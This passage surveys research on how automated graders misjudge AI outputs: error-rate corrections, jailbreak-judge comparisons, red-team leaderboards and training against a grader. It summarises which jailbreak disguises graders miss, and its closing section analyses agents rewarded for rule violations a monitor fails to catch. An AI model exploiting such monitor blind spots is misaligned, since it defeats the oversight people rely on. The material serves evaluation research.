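When a developer uses the formula to correct two versions with the same old error rates, the false-alarm rate cancels out and the correction divides the measured difference by J. If the error rates haven't changed, this undoes the grader's shrinkage of the true difference. If they have changed, the division also enlarges the error that the change caused. Successive versions often have similar true risks, so there is little shrinkage to undo and the enlarged error matters more. Dividing by a positive J never changes the sign of the difference, so an old correction can't fix a comparison that ranks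 the two versions in the wrong order.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example from product testing in which a team compares a changed system with the current one. The grader accepts 90% of the current system's good outputs and rejects 95% of its bad ones. The change raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, but the grader accepts only 87% of the new system's good outputs. The measured change is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Correcting the measured change by dividing it by the current system's J of 0.85 gives −0.29 points. To fix this, Schultzberg proposes having people label outputs from both systems.

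### A shared correction on exam questions

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. In one series, J was 0.3 on the first model and progressively higher on the second, but the correction used the same error rates for both. The bias grew as the gap in J widened. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. In another series, the gap stayed at 0.05 while the grader's overall quality varied. Even this small gap made the shared correction's intervals too optimistic at moderate values of J, and more so at low values.

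Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true label. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model and Gemma 3 as its possible replacement, so the graders' error rates came from Qwen's answers alone. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen, in percentage points.

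| Subject | Grader | True difference | Measured difference | After the shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
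| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In every row, the shared correction moved the estimate further from the truth. The worst case was biology, where Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The wrong model already came out ahead in the raw comparison, and the correction made the error much larger. The wrong conclusion also looked certain, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −49 to −19 points and so excluded zero.

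In the first law row, by contrast, Mistral Large more than doubled the apparent accuracy of both models but raised each by almost the same number of points, so the measured difference between them happened to be nearly correct. Dividing that difference by a small J made it too large.

The mathematics results show that checking the assumption can mislead. Mistral Large had a J of 0.52 on Qwen's answers and 0.40 on Gemma 3's, and the confidence interval for the gap included zero. A developer who reused the correction on that basis would have reported that Gemma 3 was clearly worse when the two models were practically equal. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap in J with its interval, but treats a small gap as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. The check also requires true labels for the new model, so reuse saves fewer labels than it was supposed to.

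Fiedler also divided the same total number of labels between the two models and gave each its own tuned prediction-powered correction. In mathematics, this gave a difference of about −1 point with both graders, close to the truth. In biology, it restored the right sign but overstated Gemma 3's lead, at about 14 or 15 points. Using prediction-powered inference with only the old model's labels would not have helped. Fiedler proves that its weight λ must equal 1 ÷ J for the estimate to remain unbiased when the two models' accuracies differ, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

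### Successive versions of coding agents

Reusing a correction between models from different companies might be unusually hard. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested a case developers face more often, where a new version replaces an older one in the same product line.

The main data came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to fix a reported fault in open-source software and the project's own tests determine whether the fix works. Li used 250 of the benchmark's issues and 35 public submissions that ran different models and settings on the same agent framework. Three graders (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) read each issue and the proposed code change and judged, without seeing the test results, whether the change solved the problem. Before looking at any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions to compare, which made 60 comparisons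 across the three graders.

The uncorrected comparisons were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. When Li corrected the new version's measured success rate using the grader's error rates on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate fell below zero or above 100%, and Li had to set it to 0% or 100%.

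Changes in the graders' error rates explain only part of the increase. Li also simulated graders whose errors did not depend on which agent wrote the code, and reusing the correction still multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real graders. The real graders' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction greatly amplified the effects of both the change in error rates and the random error in estimating them. Claude Opus 5.5, the fourth model used as a grader, judged only part of the sample because of an outage, and its error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

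#### Stronger agents' failures are harder to spot

The more issues an agent solved, the more often the graders accepted its failed attempts. These acceptances are misses if a failed fix counts as the harmful output. Across the 35 agents, Gemini's miss rate ranged from 7.5% to 95%, and GPT-6 Sol's from 2% to 69%. Stronger agents fail on different issues from weaker ones, so Li also compared agents that had failed on the same issue. The graders still accepted failed attempts from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

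Li repeated the test with eight configurations of another agent framework, OpenHands, and found the same pattern. The follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it extends the result to other agents but not to other tasks.

The cause is unclear. Stronger agents might write more persuasive summaries of their work, so Li randomly added each agent's closing message to what the graders saw. The share of failed fixes they accepted changed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, with no clear effect for any grader. The tests might also wrongly fail more good work from strong agents. GPT-5.5, reviewing with access to the maintainers' fix, disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed fixes that most graders had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. People have not yet reviewed the disputed cases. A strong agent's failed attempt may look more like a correct solution, but Li's experiments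 don't establish this.

Whatever the cause, the pattern makes an upgrade look better than it is. In one case, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 0.4 points fewer issues than the old one, a difference well within random variation. Labels from GPT-5 mini showed an improvement of 8.0 points, and labels from GPT-6 Sol showed an improvement of 9.6. Both intervals excluded zero. Applying the old version's correction would have enlarged these false improvements.

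#### Two other kinds of agent

Li's results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing tasks, are less extreme. Experts and 15 automated evaluators had judged whether the same 1,106 attempts by four agents succeeded. Correcting one agent's results with error rates from another raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points and made 58% of the comparisons worse. With simulated evaluators whose errors did not depend on the agent, the same correction left the average error unchanged or reduced it by about 15%. The increase therefore came from real differences in the evaluators' error rates between agents. The agents were separate products, not successive versions of one, so the result shows how poorly a correction transfers between products.

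A third data set, from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, shows how such differences can arise. On retail tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the official reward, but almost 18 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the grader.

The benchmark's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent did this in every conversation, while the GPT-4o agent did it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The official reward depends only on whether the customer's records end up correct. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in about 32% of its rejections of the Claude agent's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of the GPT-4o agent's. Li points out that the grader may have been right under the written policy, even though the official reward counts these rejections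 as errors. A developer must therefore decide which standard counts as true before measuring error rates. The grader's error rates on one agent would not have corrected the other's results, because the agents broke the rule at such different rates.

### What carries over from success to harm

Almost all of these studies measure whether an output was correct or a task succeeded, not whether anything was harmful. The δ ÷ J formula holds for any binary label, but when harm is rare, false alarms matter much more than misses.

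In Li's data, both successes and failures were common, so a change in either error rate could shift the result substantially. Suppose instead that a more capable assistant has a true risk of 2%, but its harmful outputs are harder to recognise and the grader's miss rate rises by 25 points, about as much as in the coding study. The old correction would then put the risk at 1.3%, about a third too low. By contrast, a rise of only two points in the false-alarm rate would more than double the estimate.

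At lower risks, even a tiny change in the grader's error rates can badly distort the corrected risk. The earlier grader had a 20% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If its false-alarm rate rose to 0.12% on a new version with a true risk of 0.01%, the old correction would give about 0.035%, three and a half times the true figure. The false alarms that OpenAI suspected when it compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor would be a change of this kind.

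The huge increases in Li's coding results may not carry over to safety grading, because they depended on very weak graders. A safety grader with a J of 0.75 would enlarge δ by only a third. But the studies give good reason to doubt that a grader's error rates stay the same from one system to the next, since the rates differed greatly between systems even though the graders and their instructions did not change. None of the studies measures how much a safety grader's false-alarm rate changes between releases, which a developer whose system has a low true risk would most need to know.

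### Testing whether an old calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking each new system before reusing an old calibration. Their graders give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and the procedure has three steps:

1. On the old system, fit a curve that converts the cheap grader's score into the expected value of the expensive label.
2. For each new system, obtain the expensive label for a small random sample of outputs.
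3. Subtract the curve's predictions from those labels and average the differences. If the average is clearly different from zero, fit a new curve or decline to report an absolute figure for that system.

The average difference in the third step directly estimates the calibration's bias on the new system, so you can run the test without knowing why the grader's errors might have changed.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems. The calibration curve from the base system also fitted three others: a near-copy of the base system, a system with a more expensive model, and one with a rewritten prompt. It did not fit the fifth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful. That system's expensive labels averaged 0.31 below the curve's predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, so without the test, the curve would have greatly overrated it. The expensive labels came from GPT-5,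 so the results may not hold for human labels.

An unhelpful system is also easy to catch, and rare harm would be much harder. Suppose the developer in the running example uses the harmful shares of flagged and passed outputs (about 25% and 0.4%) as the curve, and the true risk then doubles to 4% while the grader's error rates stay the same. The old curve would predict a risk of only 2.4%. Lee and colleagues also found this method to be biased when the share of harmful outputs changes. The test could reveal the problem, but by the usual power calculation the developer would need about 840 human labels for an 80% chance of detecting it.

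Passing the test shows only that the errors roughly cancel on average. A calibration could overstate the risk for medical questions and understate it for financial ones and still pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing labels and predictions within each tenth of the score range, which would catch some of these cases but would require more labels.

#### Using accuracy as a warning sign

A developer with very few labels might check whether accuracy is similar on the old and new material. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this idea on graders that state a probability that an answer is correct. The study adjusted those probabilities using labels from one type of task, such as mathematics, and applied the same adjustment to another, such as summarisation. The main experiment covered eight graders and eight types of task, for 448 transfers.

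Platt scaling, a two-parameter adjustment, made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of transfers when fitted on old labels. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new task reduced this to 12%. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, made them less accurate in 13% of transfers with old labels and 9% with new ones. Switching to temperature scaling therefore helped almost as much as fitting Platt scaling on new labels. Each type of task had only 40 items, so individual results are noisy, but the averages suggest that even a few new labels are useful.

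The accuracy gap between the two tasks was a poor predictor of how badly the adjustment transferred. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and only 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. Afrin and Shihab show why with an example in which two tasks have the same accuracy and the same distribution of scores. High scores go with correct answers on the first task but with wrong answers on the second, so a calibration from the first is perfect there and badly wrong on the second.

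They also used the gap to build a formal test that rejects a calibration only when the calibration's error must exceed a set limit. The test made no false rejections in their simulations, but with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the bad transfers, so a calibration that it does not reject could easily be a bad one.

### Why a fixed check set misses a changed system

*Who Drifted* re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, which can reveal that a grader has changed, but some verdicts also vary from run to run. When Li had the three graders score 100 of the same code changes a second time, 9% to 14% of the verdicts differed.

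The same check misses a change in the system. Suppose the developer in the running example has a check set containing only the old assistant's outputs, and the new assistant writes in a style that raises the grader's false-alarm rate to 7%. On the check set, the grader still wrongly flags 5% of the safe outputs and misses 20% of the harmful ones, so the check detects no change. The old correction gives a risk of 4.6% for the new assistant.

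A larger check set would only measure the old error rates more precisely. Adding outputs from many different systems would show how widely the error rates vary, and the developer could use that spread to set plausible ranges for the next system. But in Li's data the spread was so wide that such ranges would have been nearly useless.

The developer can detect the change only with true labels for the new system's outputs. If the grader's verdicts on the fixed set are stable but its error rates on the new outputs have changed, the new system is the likely cause. If both have changed, the grader has changed, and the developer can't tell from these two checks whether the new system has also affected the error rates.

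Li recommends choosing tasks at random, obtaining true labels for both versions' results on each, and applying tuned prediction-powered inference to the difference between the versions. The method remains valid in large samples no matter how the grader's errors depend on the version, but it saves few labels. With 80 labelled tasks from the coding benchmark, using the graders narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%.

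The number of true labels also limits how small a change a developer can detect. In Li's example, two versions of a system differ by five percentage points in success rate and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. With a pool of 300 tasks, the developer would need true labels for 217 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A grader as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench would reduce this to 202.

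## Comparisons of safety graders with human labels

Papers that compare a safety grader with human labels usually report two percentages, recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are correct.

These two figures are enough to calculate how far off the measured risk was. Suppose the grader correctly flags *T* outputs. The number of harmful outputs is then *T* ÷ recall, and the number of flagged outputs is *T* ÷ precision. Dividing the second number by the first gives:

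measured risk ÷ true risk = recall ÷ precision

In the running example, recall is 80% and precision is 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%, so the measured risk is 3.25 times the true risk. On R-Judge, the grader flagged 65.5% of conversations and the experts flagged 52.5%, a ratio of 1.25. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the grader's error rates stay the same, so a ratio measured on a labelled sample holds only for outputs with the same share of harm.

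### Four graders on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 responses to harmful requests. The responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as true. The graders were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose language models given a short written instruction.

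Gao's counts imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful, a true risk of 45%. The last column of the table applies each grader's miss and false-alarm rates to a set where only 2% of outputs are harmful.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Measured ÷ true | Measured risk (true risk 45%) | Measured risk if the true risk were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 117% | 53% | 18% |
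| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 80% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Qwen2.5-3B missed about 254 harmful responses, but 16 of its 18 flags were correct, so someone who checked only the flags would have preferred it to the HarmBench classifier. Phi-3.5-mini's crossing point, the true risk at which its measured risk is correct, is about 26%. It understates the risk on this set, where the true risk is higher, and would overstate it sevenfold at a true risk of 2%.

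The three language models are much smaller than the graders that large developers use, and they received only the first 512 tokens of each response. Gao also did not tune the three models' instructions. Some of the low recall may come from the wording of those instructions, given how much the measured risk varied across the twelve wordings Zhang tested.

### The HarmBench classifier on another set

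The HarmBench classifier overstated the risk on Gao's set but understated it in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). That paper compared the classifier with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models. Each request included an added string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to get past refusals. People labelled 48 of the responses (4.6%) as harmful.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | False alarms | Measured ÷ true |
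|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 142% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 135% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 121% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 69% |

The classifier's miss rate was 44% here, but 3% on the validation set its developers built. OpenAI Moderation came closest to the correct total, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct.

The measured risk also depended on the threshold for calling a response harmful. One grader scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a measured risk of 4.6%, which matches the figure from human labels. Counting only scores of 5, as some earlier work does, gave 1.3%.

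Papers sometimes divide errors by the wrong total, which hides the crossing point. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how timing and language affect model safety, had experts check 270 responses. The grader missed 26 harmful responses and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. The grader's reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses were harmful, so it missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

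The paper concludes that its reported attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. On the checked sample, where about 72% of answers were harmful, the measured rate was about 8% too low. But the grader was equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers, so if the same error rates applied to a model that produced harmful answers less than half the time, the measured rate would be too high.

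### Labelling only what a grader has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests and five ways of making the requests, from asking directly to automated attacks. A grader called StrongREJECT scored the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged, because most of the others were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget.

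People rated 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 and above counted as harmful. About 22% were harmful. The paper gives the counts as 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but it reports these as 78% and 22% of the total, which is the wrong way round. The counts must be the correct figures because the paper also says that each higher rating was less common than the one before, so ratings 1 and 2 must make up at least 40% of the total. The share of harmful outputs depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample, so it is not StrongREJECT's precision in general.

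#### Accuracy near chance

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these outputs. Because half of the outputs were harmful, accuracy equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, and a grader no better than chance scores 50%. Three of the graders scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall, or a J of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. Changing their thresholds did not solve the problem.

The paper attributes the poor results to three differences between these outputs and the ones on which developers usually validate graders:

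- **Attack shift:** an attack can distort the model's output, for example by making the text garbled or unusual.
- **Model shift:** models write differently. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.
- **Data shift:** some subjects are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

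The researchers also made the test harder by keeping only outputs that another grader had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that any grader would correctly label safe. A grader that is right on 55% of the other 100 would still be right on 95.5% of the total. This selection probably explains part of the gap between these results and the HarmBench classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's comparison. The "coin flip" therefore describes how well graders sort flagged outputs.

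Combining graders would not have helped much, because they made the same mistakes. Three of the graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other graders got wrong. On some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues also offer a set of 41 easier requests, on which the graders' average accuracy rises to 70%. But they chose those requests by how accurately the graders had judged them, so some of the improvement is probably luck and would disappear with new outputs.

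#### Attacks that generate many outputs

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request with small random changes to the wording. As in any long search, more attempts produce more false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack.

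They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first, though people would still need to check the flagged outputs. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being correct, ten flagged outputs would include at least one harmful one about 92% of the time. But if a model never gives a harmful answer to some request, every flag for that request is false, however many are collected.

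#### Why correcting for precision gives a floor

Gao also recommends multiplying the measured rate by precision. Rearranging the ratio shows what this does:

measured risk × precision = true risk × recall

Both sides equal the share of outputs that the grader flags correctly. The corrected figure is a lower bound on the true risk, just as a count of confirmed flags is, because recall can't exceed 100%.

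The HarmBench classifier missed very little on Gao's set, and the correction lowers the measured risk from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction lowers the measured risk from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true value. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

Labeling only the flagged outputs can't show how far the floor is below the true risk, because it misses harmful outputs that the grader didn't flag. Suppose a grader flags 10% of outputs and 22% of those flags are correct, which gives a floor of 2.2%. If 1% of the unflagged outputs are also harmful, they add 0.9 percentage points, and the true risk is 3.1%.

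The correction can also rank attacks wrongly. If a grader flags 90% of the harmful outputs from one attack and 45% from another, the second will appear half as successful after the correction, even if both produce the same number. Best-of-N's fall to last place would be better supported if people had also labelled some unflagged outputs from each attack.

In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a safety guard for coding agents. They audited equal numbers of runs that their grader had labeled as successful and failed attacks. In the final evaluation, 96% of the success labels and all of the failure labels were correct. Every error they found was a false alarm, but they warn that the grader could still miss successful attacks.

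A few missed attacks could change the measured rate more than those false alarms. One agent's measured attack success rate was 10.4% with the guard in use. If 4% of those successes were false, they would raise the measured rate by about 0.4 points. If 3% of the apparent failures were really successes, they would lower it by about 2.7 points. Even checking 100 apparent failures and finding no errors would not rule out a 3% error rate.

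### A sample balanced on the grader's verdict

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how easily jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) could make leading models help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Three graders based on GPT-5.4-mini scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content. A response counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough.

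Members of the organisation's red team, who test models by attacking them, labelled 600 responses. The combined grader wrongly flagged 8 of 354 safe responses, or 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones, or 23.6%. These rates put the crossing point, the share of harmful responses at which false flags and misses cancel out, at 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 23.6), or about 9%.

But the rates are calculated from raw pooled counts. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of the 600 responses so that about half were flagged, and they did not reweight the results to account for this. Those 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that jailbreaks often worked on. People labeled 6 of the 194 flagged responses as safe and 58 of the 206 unflagged responses as harmful.

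The next table shows what these counts imply for different shares of flagged responses in the full test. It treats the flagged and unflagged groups as random samples, which is only roughly true because the researchers also balanced the sample by model, subject and dataset.

| Measured risk in the full test | Implied true risk | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
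| 10% | 35% | 72% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% | 4% |
| 50% | 63% | 23% | 4.1% | 15% |

The 9% crossing point and the 23.6% miss rate are therefore unreliable. The direction of the bias is more certain. Based on these counts, the grader understates the risk for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro unless it flags more than 90% of their responses.

The other 200 responses were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None was harmful, but the grader flagged two, both from GPT-5.5. The grader thus slightly overstated the risk for one of the most robust models and understated it for the weakest, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

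*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) is more explicit about the limits of such a sample. Its audit of 240 responses deliberately included many on which automated graders disagreed, and it warns that the resulting proportions are not estimates of attack success. People labeled 108 of the responses ambiguous. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the remaining 132. Because this result reflects how GPT-4o handles difficult cases, it can't be used to estimate how often the model errs in an ordinary test.

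#### Checking only the disagreements

In the leaderboard check, the grader's miss rate was initially 28.5% and its false-alarm rate 2.9%. Reviewers then re-labelled all 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They overturned 18 of the human labels, which lowered both error rates.

This procedure can only make the grader look better. If the grader and the first labeller had made the same mistake on one of the 516 responses where they agreed, nobody would have looked at it again. Re-labelling a random sample of those responses would have shown how common such mistakes were.

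The review still corrected a real problem. The first labellers had marked five of GPT-5.5's 100 responses as harmful, and reviewers overturned all five labels.

#### Misses and the leaderboard's threshold

The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject. If the pooled miss rate applied, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average. If errors were also independent, it would fall below the threshold about a third of the time.

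The grader's errors also varied by subject. It missed 33% of the harmful responses in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, and most of its false alarms were in chemistry. At a 33% miss rate, even a biology jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average and would usually fail the test. Ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 did pass, so the misses can't be spread evenly over all jailbreaks. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than the same result in cybersecurity would be.

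Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more successful jailbreaks than the grader found. They argue that the models can still be compared because the grader's error rates were similar across them. Its miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%), but the sample contained no harmful responses from Claude or GPT, so it can't be used to estimate the miss rates for those models.

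### Errors by category and by disguise

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety graders on 35,508 Chinese-language responses to disguised harmful requests. Language models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked between 20% and 80% of them, depending on how much the models had disagreed. The results therefore measure how far the graders differ from a better surrogate for the true labels, which humans had partly corrected.

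By those labels, about 20% of the responses were unsafe. The unsafe rates from five of the seven graders were between 36% and 78% of that rate, while YuFeng-XGuard's was 113% of it and PolyGuard's was 317%. These figures count Qwen3Guard's "disputed" verdicts as safe, which puts its rate at 73% of the labeled rate. Counting them as unsafe raises this to 120%, so Qwen3Guard then overestimates the unsafe rate instead of underestimating it.

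How often graders disagreed with the reference labels varied only moderately between the seven categories of harm. Leaving out PolyGuard, the rate ranged from 14% to 24% on disguised requests. It varied far more for PolyGuard, which on plain requests disagreed with the labels on 32% of responses about unethical content and 95% of those about violence and terrorism.

Graders disagreed with the human labels more often on disguised requests than on plain ones in 45 of the 49 combinations of grader and category. The graders did not necessarily become less reliable, because disguised requests also produced far more unsafe responses for them to miss. Llama Guard 4 disagreed with the labels on about 18% of disguised requests, and misses accounted for 11 of those 18 percentage points. On plain requests, about 2% of responses were unsafe, so misses could have contributed at most about two points.

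The kind of disguise mattered much more than the category. Two of the disguises used acrostics, texts in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. The graders caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe responses on one, and between 1% and 26% on the other. These two disguises also worked best on the models, producing unsafe responses 70% and 91% of the time. The graders had the opposite problem with requests split into fragments, where the median false-alarm rate was 42%. A developer could therefore raise or lower the measured risk, apart from any change in the true risk, by changing the mix of disguises in a test.

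Some of the apparent errors may be differences of policy. For example, the benchmark's rules classify as unsafe a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard marked the translation as safe, which counts as a miss. Many people would agree with that verdict, and a developer with a narrower policy would calculate a lower miss rate from the same verdicts.

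### Graders told the consequences of their verdicts

Even with the same grader and the same outputs, the measured risk can change if the instructions mention what will happen to the system being judged. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same 1,520 responses under four conditions, for 18,240 verdicts. One condition gave no information about consequences. The others added a short statement that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be widely used.

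The graders generally became more lenient. The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1-32B on responses that were misleading or subtly harmful. It flagged 33.1% of them under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide use. The researchers had expected that statement to make graders stricter.

The typical effect was smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency across two safety benchmarks, but the detailed results in their appendix average 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share of flagged responses there fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Most of the increases were on one of the two benchmarks.

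The experiment used no new human labels, so it shows a change in the graders' verdicts more clearly than a change in their accuracy. The effect was largest on borderline responses, which have no agreed correct verdict. The researchers also did not test a statement of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so adding any text about a safety programme may produce some of the effect.

Leniency can even bring the measured risk closer to the truth. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that low-scoring models would be shut down, the share of overtly harmful HarmBench responses it flagged fell from 96% to 92%, so its miss rate doubled. The share of responses written to be safe that it flagged also fell, from 10% to 7.3%. At a true risk of 2%, these changes would lower the measured risk from 11.7% to 9.0%. If a developer added the shutdown statement between two releases, the measured risk would therefore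 fall by 2.7 points even if the system had not changed.

Reading the grader's reasoning might not reveal the cause. A keyword search of 4,560 written explanations from DeepSeek-R1-32B found no reference to the consequences, though it could have missed indirect references. A simple precaution is to keep the instructions identical between releases and leave out what the verdicts are for.

### Applying a comparison to the next system

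Comparing a safety grader with human labels can show the size and direction of its error on the sample that people labelled. Both may differ on another system, as they did for the HarmBench classifier, whose ratios were 117% and 69%.

A grader can agree with human labels without recognising harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a grader that only looks for apologies will agree with the human labels. It will then misjudge a system that apologises before giving a harmful answer, or one that refuses without apologising.

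In one test, eleven graders compared pairs of answers that differed only in an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version as safer, while Command R tended to choose the one without the apology. Graders that agreed more with people were not consistently less sensitive to such details. These models are now old, and newer graders may behave differently, but we could not tell from a high agreement score alone.

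The AI Security Leaderboard also ranks some systems whose responses people didn't check. Its main results cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the 600-response check. The other labelled responses came from earlier models by the same companies. The grader found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. People could test that result by labelling a random sample of those two models' responses that the grader passed.

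## Training experiments in which the cheap label is the reward

A developer can use a grader to train a system as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, the system produces several answers to a request, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Choosing among finished systems by measured risk already makes the chosen system look safer than it is. Training repeats such choices thousands of times and changes the system with them, so the system's outputs move away from those that were used to measure the grader's errors.

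The grader's miss rate can rise in four steps:

1. Harmful outputs that the grader flags get a low score, so training makes them rarer.
2. Harmful outputs that the grader misses score about as well as safe ones, so training does little to discourage them directly.
3. Some of the missed harm disappears anyway, for instance because the system learns to refuse a whole class of requests.
4. If missed harm shrinks more slowly than flagged harm, it makes up a growing share of the harm that remains. That share is the miss rate.

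Suppose a developer trains the assistant in the running example against its own grader. Training removes 90% of what the grader flags, including false alarms, but only a quarter of the harm the grader misses.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Harmful and missed | 40 | 30 |
| Safe but flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Measured risk | 6.5% | 0.65% |
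| True risk | 2% | 0.46% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 65% |

The assistant produces 77% less harm, but the measured risk has fallen by 90%. The false-alarm rate has also fallen, from 5% to about 0.5%, so the old Rogan–Gladen correction now gives (0.65% − 5%) ÷ 0.75, or −5.8%. The developer would report this as zero. If training continued until the grader flagged nothing, the measured risk would be zero no matter how many of the 30 missed outputs remained.

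Training can also increase the harm that the label misses. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking a rule earns one extra point, and the agent loses five points if the monitor notices. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If the monitor catches 80% of violations overall but only 10% of one kind, the agent has an incentive to avoid most violations but commit that kind. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent better at evading the monitor and less safe. The argument concerns incentives, and only experiments can show how often a system finds such a gap.

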